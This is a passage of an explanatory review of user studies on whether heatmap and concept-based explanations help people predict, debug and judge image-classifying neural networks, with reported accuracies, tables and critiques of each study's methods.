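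Participants with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time and the others 55.1%, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.045). Both groups scored below the 71% they would have got by always answering "yes", since the network reported an animal in ten of the 14 photos, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants could have picked up this strategy from the examples, where the network had reported an animal in nine of every 12.

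Participants had the most trouble with the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they were right about 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the missed animals. (The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% and 43.8% for the two kinds of mistake, which may be the figures for people who saw heatmaps.) Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but the researchers had chosen the photos so that it was right in only 42.9%.

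The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. In the heatmap group, 83.9% of these were things a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or a tail, compared with 54.6% in the group without heatmaps, which mentioned the background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties like contrast and lighting, which have no particular location. A person who knows that legs matter also can't tell from that alone how far the score would drop in a photo where tall grass hides the legs. The researchers suggest adding a global measure such as TCAV to the heatmaps, but they didn't test this in the experiment.

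In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), Im, Andreas and Zhou gave people with machine learning experience two tasks closer to a developer's work. In one, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a photo correctly. Both networks were supposed to detect trains and buses, but the researchers had trained one on mislabelled photos, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. In the other, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photo would change the network's answer.

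Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the study included an "oracle", a set of artificial heatmaps designed to indicate the right answer by simple rules. Some participants saw heatmaps only for the training examples, and others saw them for the test photos as well.

| Heatmaps | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
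| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without heatmaps was significant after correction for multiple tests. The sample was small, with margins of error of about ten percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The difference closest to significance was for people who saw SmoothGrad throughout, who did worse than the group without heatmaps and chose the better network 48.9% of the time (p = 0.010, against a corrected threshold of 0.0083). The oracle's weak results suggest that people can fail to find the answer even when a heatmap contains it.

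According to the abstract, explanations also helped users describe the networks more accurately, but the data support this only for the oracle on one task. On that task, 41.7% of people with oracle heatmaps mentioned that one network responded to other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of people without heatmaps and 12.5% of people with real ones. On the blur task, the most useful observation was that "no vehicle" answers did not change. It was mentioned by 83.3% of people without heatmaps, 33.3% with oracle heatmaps and 12.5% with real ones. Im and colleagues suggest that people who study each heatmap closely can miss a simple pattern across photos.

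### When heatmaps help

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of the 47 that compared saliency maps with no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect in at least one, and 30% found that the maps made people do worse in at least one. These categories overlap, and the percentages don't measure how large the effects were. Results varied more with the task than with the saliency method.

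Heatmaps helped people most consistently with finding flaws. People who saw them were more likely to notice that a network relied on something irrelevant in the photos and less likely to recommend a biased network for sale, though they didn't reject it altogether. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influence a network's output, so it helps most when the network relies on the wrong parts. In one experiment, heatmaps improved people's judgement of networks that relied on misleading correlations, but not of networks with wrong training labels or partly reset weights. Professional developers also found heatmaps useful for checking networks, although some stopped looking after finding one apparent problem in a few examples.

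Heatmaps can help with a task in one case and not in another, depending on what a person needs to know. Müller describes three experiments from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin and colleagues, 2022) that asked people to predict a network's answers. Heatmaps helped when the network was biased. They also helped when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, presumably because people could learn which part of the leaf to look at. They didn't help when the network often confused two similar species of fox, probably because the heatmaps looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong, so people could learn which part of the image the network used but not what it detected there.

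One control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking regions without using any information about the network. This group predicted the network's answers less well than people who saw no maps, so the benefit of the real heatmaps came from information about the network and not from highlighting alone.

Heatmaps rarely helped people classify the photos themselves. They could also hurt, for example by leading physicians to diagnose a disease in images of healthy patients. The main exception was teaching, where people who trained on similar categories, such as closely related species, with heatmaps as feedback did better on a later test.

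### How many concepts a reader can use

Concept explanations require the reader to check each concept, which heatmaps don't. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example in which 37 concepts explain why a network classified a photo as "bedroom". A bed adds 4.2 points, while a coffee table subtracts 1.5, a sofa 1.3 and a television 0.9. A room with a bed, a sofa and a television but no coffee table therefore gets 4.2 − 1.3 − 0.9 = 2.0 points from these four concepts. A reader who overlooks the sofa gets 3.3 instead, and one who makes several such mistakes may choose the wrong room.

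The test involved 125 Mechanical Turk workers, who saw ten photos each. Three groups had explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each photo, these workers ticked the concepts they could see, while the website added up the scores for four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example photos for each class instead of concepts.

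| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photo | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photos | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing among four classes would give 25% accuracy, so both kinds of explanation appear to have helped. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over example photos. The largest gap is 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7 points if the groups were of similar size, so the data are consistent with a modest advantage for either kind.

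The accuracies also measure different things. For the concept groups, the researchers scored the class with the highest total for the concepts each worker had ticked, instead of the worker's final answer. They also used only photos where correct ticks lead to the network's answer, so a worker who recognised every object would score 100% without understanding anything about the network. The figures therefore measure how well people spot objects when a computer does the arithmetic, not whether someone who has studied the explanations could predict the network's answer to a new photo without that help.

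In the second part of the study, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. A chart showed how many of the network's predictions each one explained correctly. As their first choice, 28% picked 8 concepts, 33% picked 16, 21% picked 32 and only 6% picked 64. In their comments, many preferred fewer concepts, although some valued correctness above everything.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing people at most 32 concepts. This limit reflects how much people are willing to read, since the first part of the study showed no turning point at 32. Recognition fell by more than ten percentage points between 8 and 16 concepts, accuracy hardly changed, and the researchers tested no more than 32. They acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. But even a generous limit would rule out showing readers every concept in the usual collections.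 One common collection of labelled images has 1,197 concepts, and concept bottleneck models for birds often use 112.

The limit applies to the concepts a reader has to check, so it doesn't rule out large dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder may have thousands of concepts, but an explanation of one photo can list just the few that contributed most. A global explanation is harder to shorten, because different photos of the same class may depend on different concepts.

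### Recognising a concept

A list of concepts can only help people if they understand what each concept means. Elisha and colleagues tested this for three concept discovery methods, ACE, multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) and their own ConEx. They showed 58 people photos, each with one concept highlighted, and asked them to pick the matching concept from five candidates for the same class. Each candidate was illustrated with typical examples. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

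| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The last two columns compare people's own descriptions of the concepts. If concepts are clear and distinct, people describe the same concept in similar words and use different words for different concepts. ConEx did best on every measure, and its advantages over both other methods were statistically significant.

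The results for MCD show that recognising a concept and telling it apart from others are separate abilities. People found more of MCD's concepts recognisable than ACE's, although the difference wasn't significant, yet they matched MCD's correctly much less often. Their descriptions of different MCD concepts were also the most alike, so they may have struggled with matching because several concepts for a class looked like variations on the same thing.

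Elisha and colleagues take the results as support for the idea that more faithful explanations are also easier to understand. Three methods are too few to establish this, and ConEx has an advantage besides faithfulness. Its concepts start out as phrases such as "yellow beak", so people probably have words for them, but they may not have words for ACE's and MCD's concepts. MCD was also one of the more faithful methods in Kumar and Ahuja's comparison of surrogates, yet people had the most trouble matching its concepts in this study.

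The participants never had to predict an answer or find a flaw, so the study can't show whether clearer concepts help people understand the network better. The same is true of the earlier tests in which people spotted the odd one out among ACE's or CRAFT's image patches. If a network relies on an unfamiliar texture, a faithful explanation may do badly on all of these tests, while a familiar but irrelevant concept would do well.

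### Concepts and heatmaps on the same task

A fair comparison would give two groups the same task and the same network, and show heatmaps to one group and concepts to the other. Müller's review includes 25 studies that compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or with other explanations. The ordinary maps did worse in 76% of them, but many of the alternatives weren't concept explanations in the sense of a named property or a direction in latent space. Müller counts similar photos from the dataset and typical examples of a class as concept-based.

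Under this broad definition, people usually did better with the alternatives than with heatmaps at classifying photos, working out which features influenced a network and detecting biases. However, in one study, heatmaps worked better than example photos when the network was wrong but certain. In another, heatmaps worked better when the network was wrong about familiar images, while examples worked better when it was right about unfamiliar ones.

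Müller also lists six studies as combining heatmaps with concepts, and reports that the combination was more helpful than ordinary heatmaps in all six. One of them is the captioned-photo experiment, in which no group received concept explanations, so at most five of the six made this comparison.

Achtibat and colleagues, who explained the woodpecker photo, tested this question more directly. They asked participants whether a network had relied on an artefact in the data. Participants did no better than chance with integrated gradients, but did better with Grad-CAM. Concept heatmaps combined with example images for each concept helped more than the ordinary heatmaps. The examples may have supplied what the heatmaps lacked in the fox experiment.

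In another of these studies, participants had to sort photos of very similar birds into the groups a network would form. Ordinary heatmaps didn't enable them to do this, but a separate map for each feature helped. Neither result shows that concepts alone are better than heatmaps, because people given the combined explanation had both. The improvements show only that the extra information is useful.

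The quality of the evidence is another reason for caution. About half of the 68 studies include no statistical test of people's performance. About half of the publications introduced a new technique and added a user study, and researchers who propose a technique have an interest in choosing tasks where it does well. Few participants were experts in the subject of the images or in AI.

### Preference

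Ramaswamy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people prefer concept explanations to heatmaps and example photos because concepts resemble the way people reason and explain things. But in the study with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, people were about as accurate with example photos as with concept explanations, and took less time.

High ratings don't guarantee better performance with heatmaps either. Müller found that heatmaps often increased people's trust in a network without improving their joint performance with it. The ranking of two explanation methods can even reverse when researchers measure performance instead of asking for ratings.

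Explanations that are easy to read can make people more likely to accept a network's wrong answers. In one experiment, heatmaps that highlighted sensible parts of a photo led people to agree with the network's answer whether or not it was right. Concept explanations could have the same effect. If a network mistakes a striped deckchair for a zebra, "because it has stripes" may be a faithful account of the error, but it also sounds reasonable, so a reader may accept the wrong answer.
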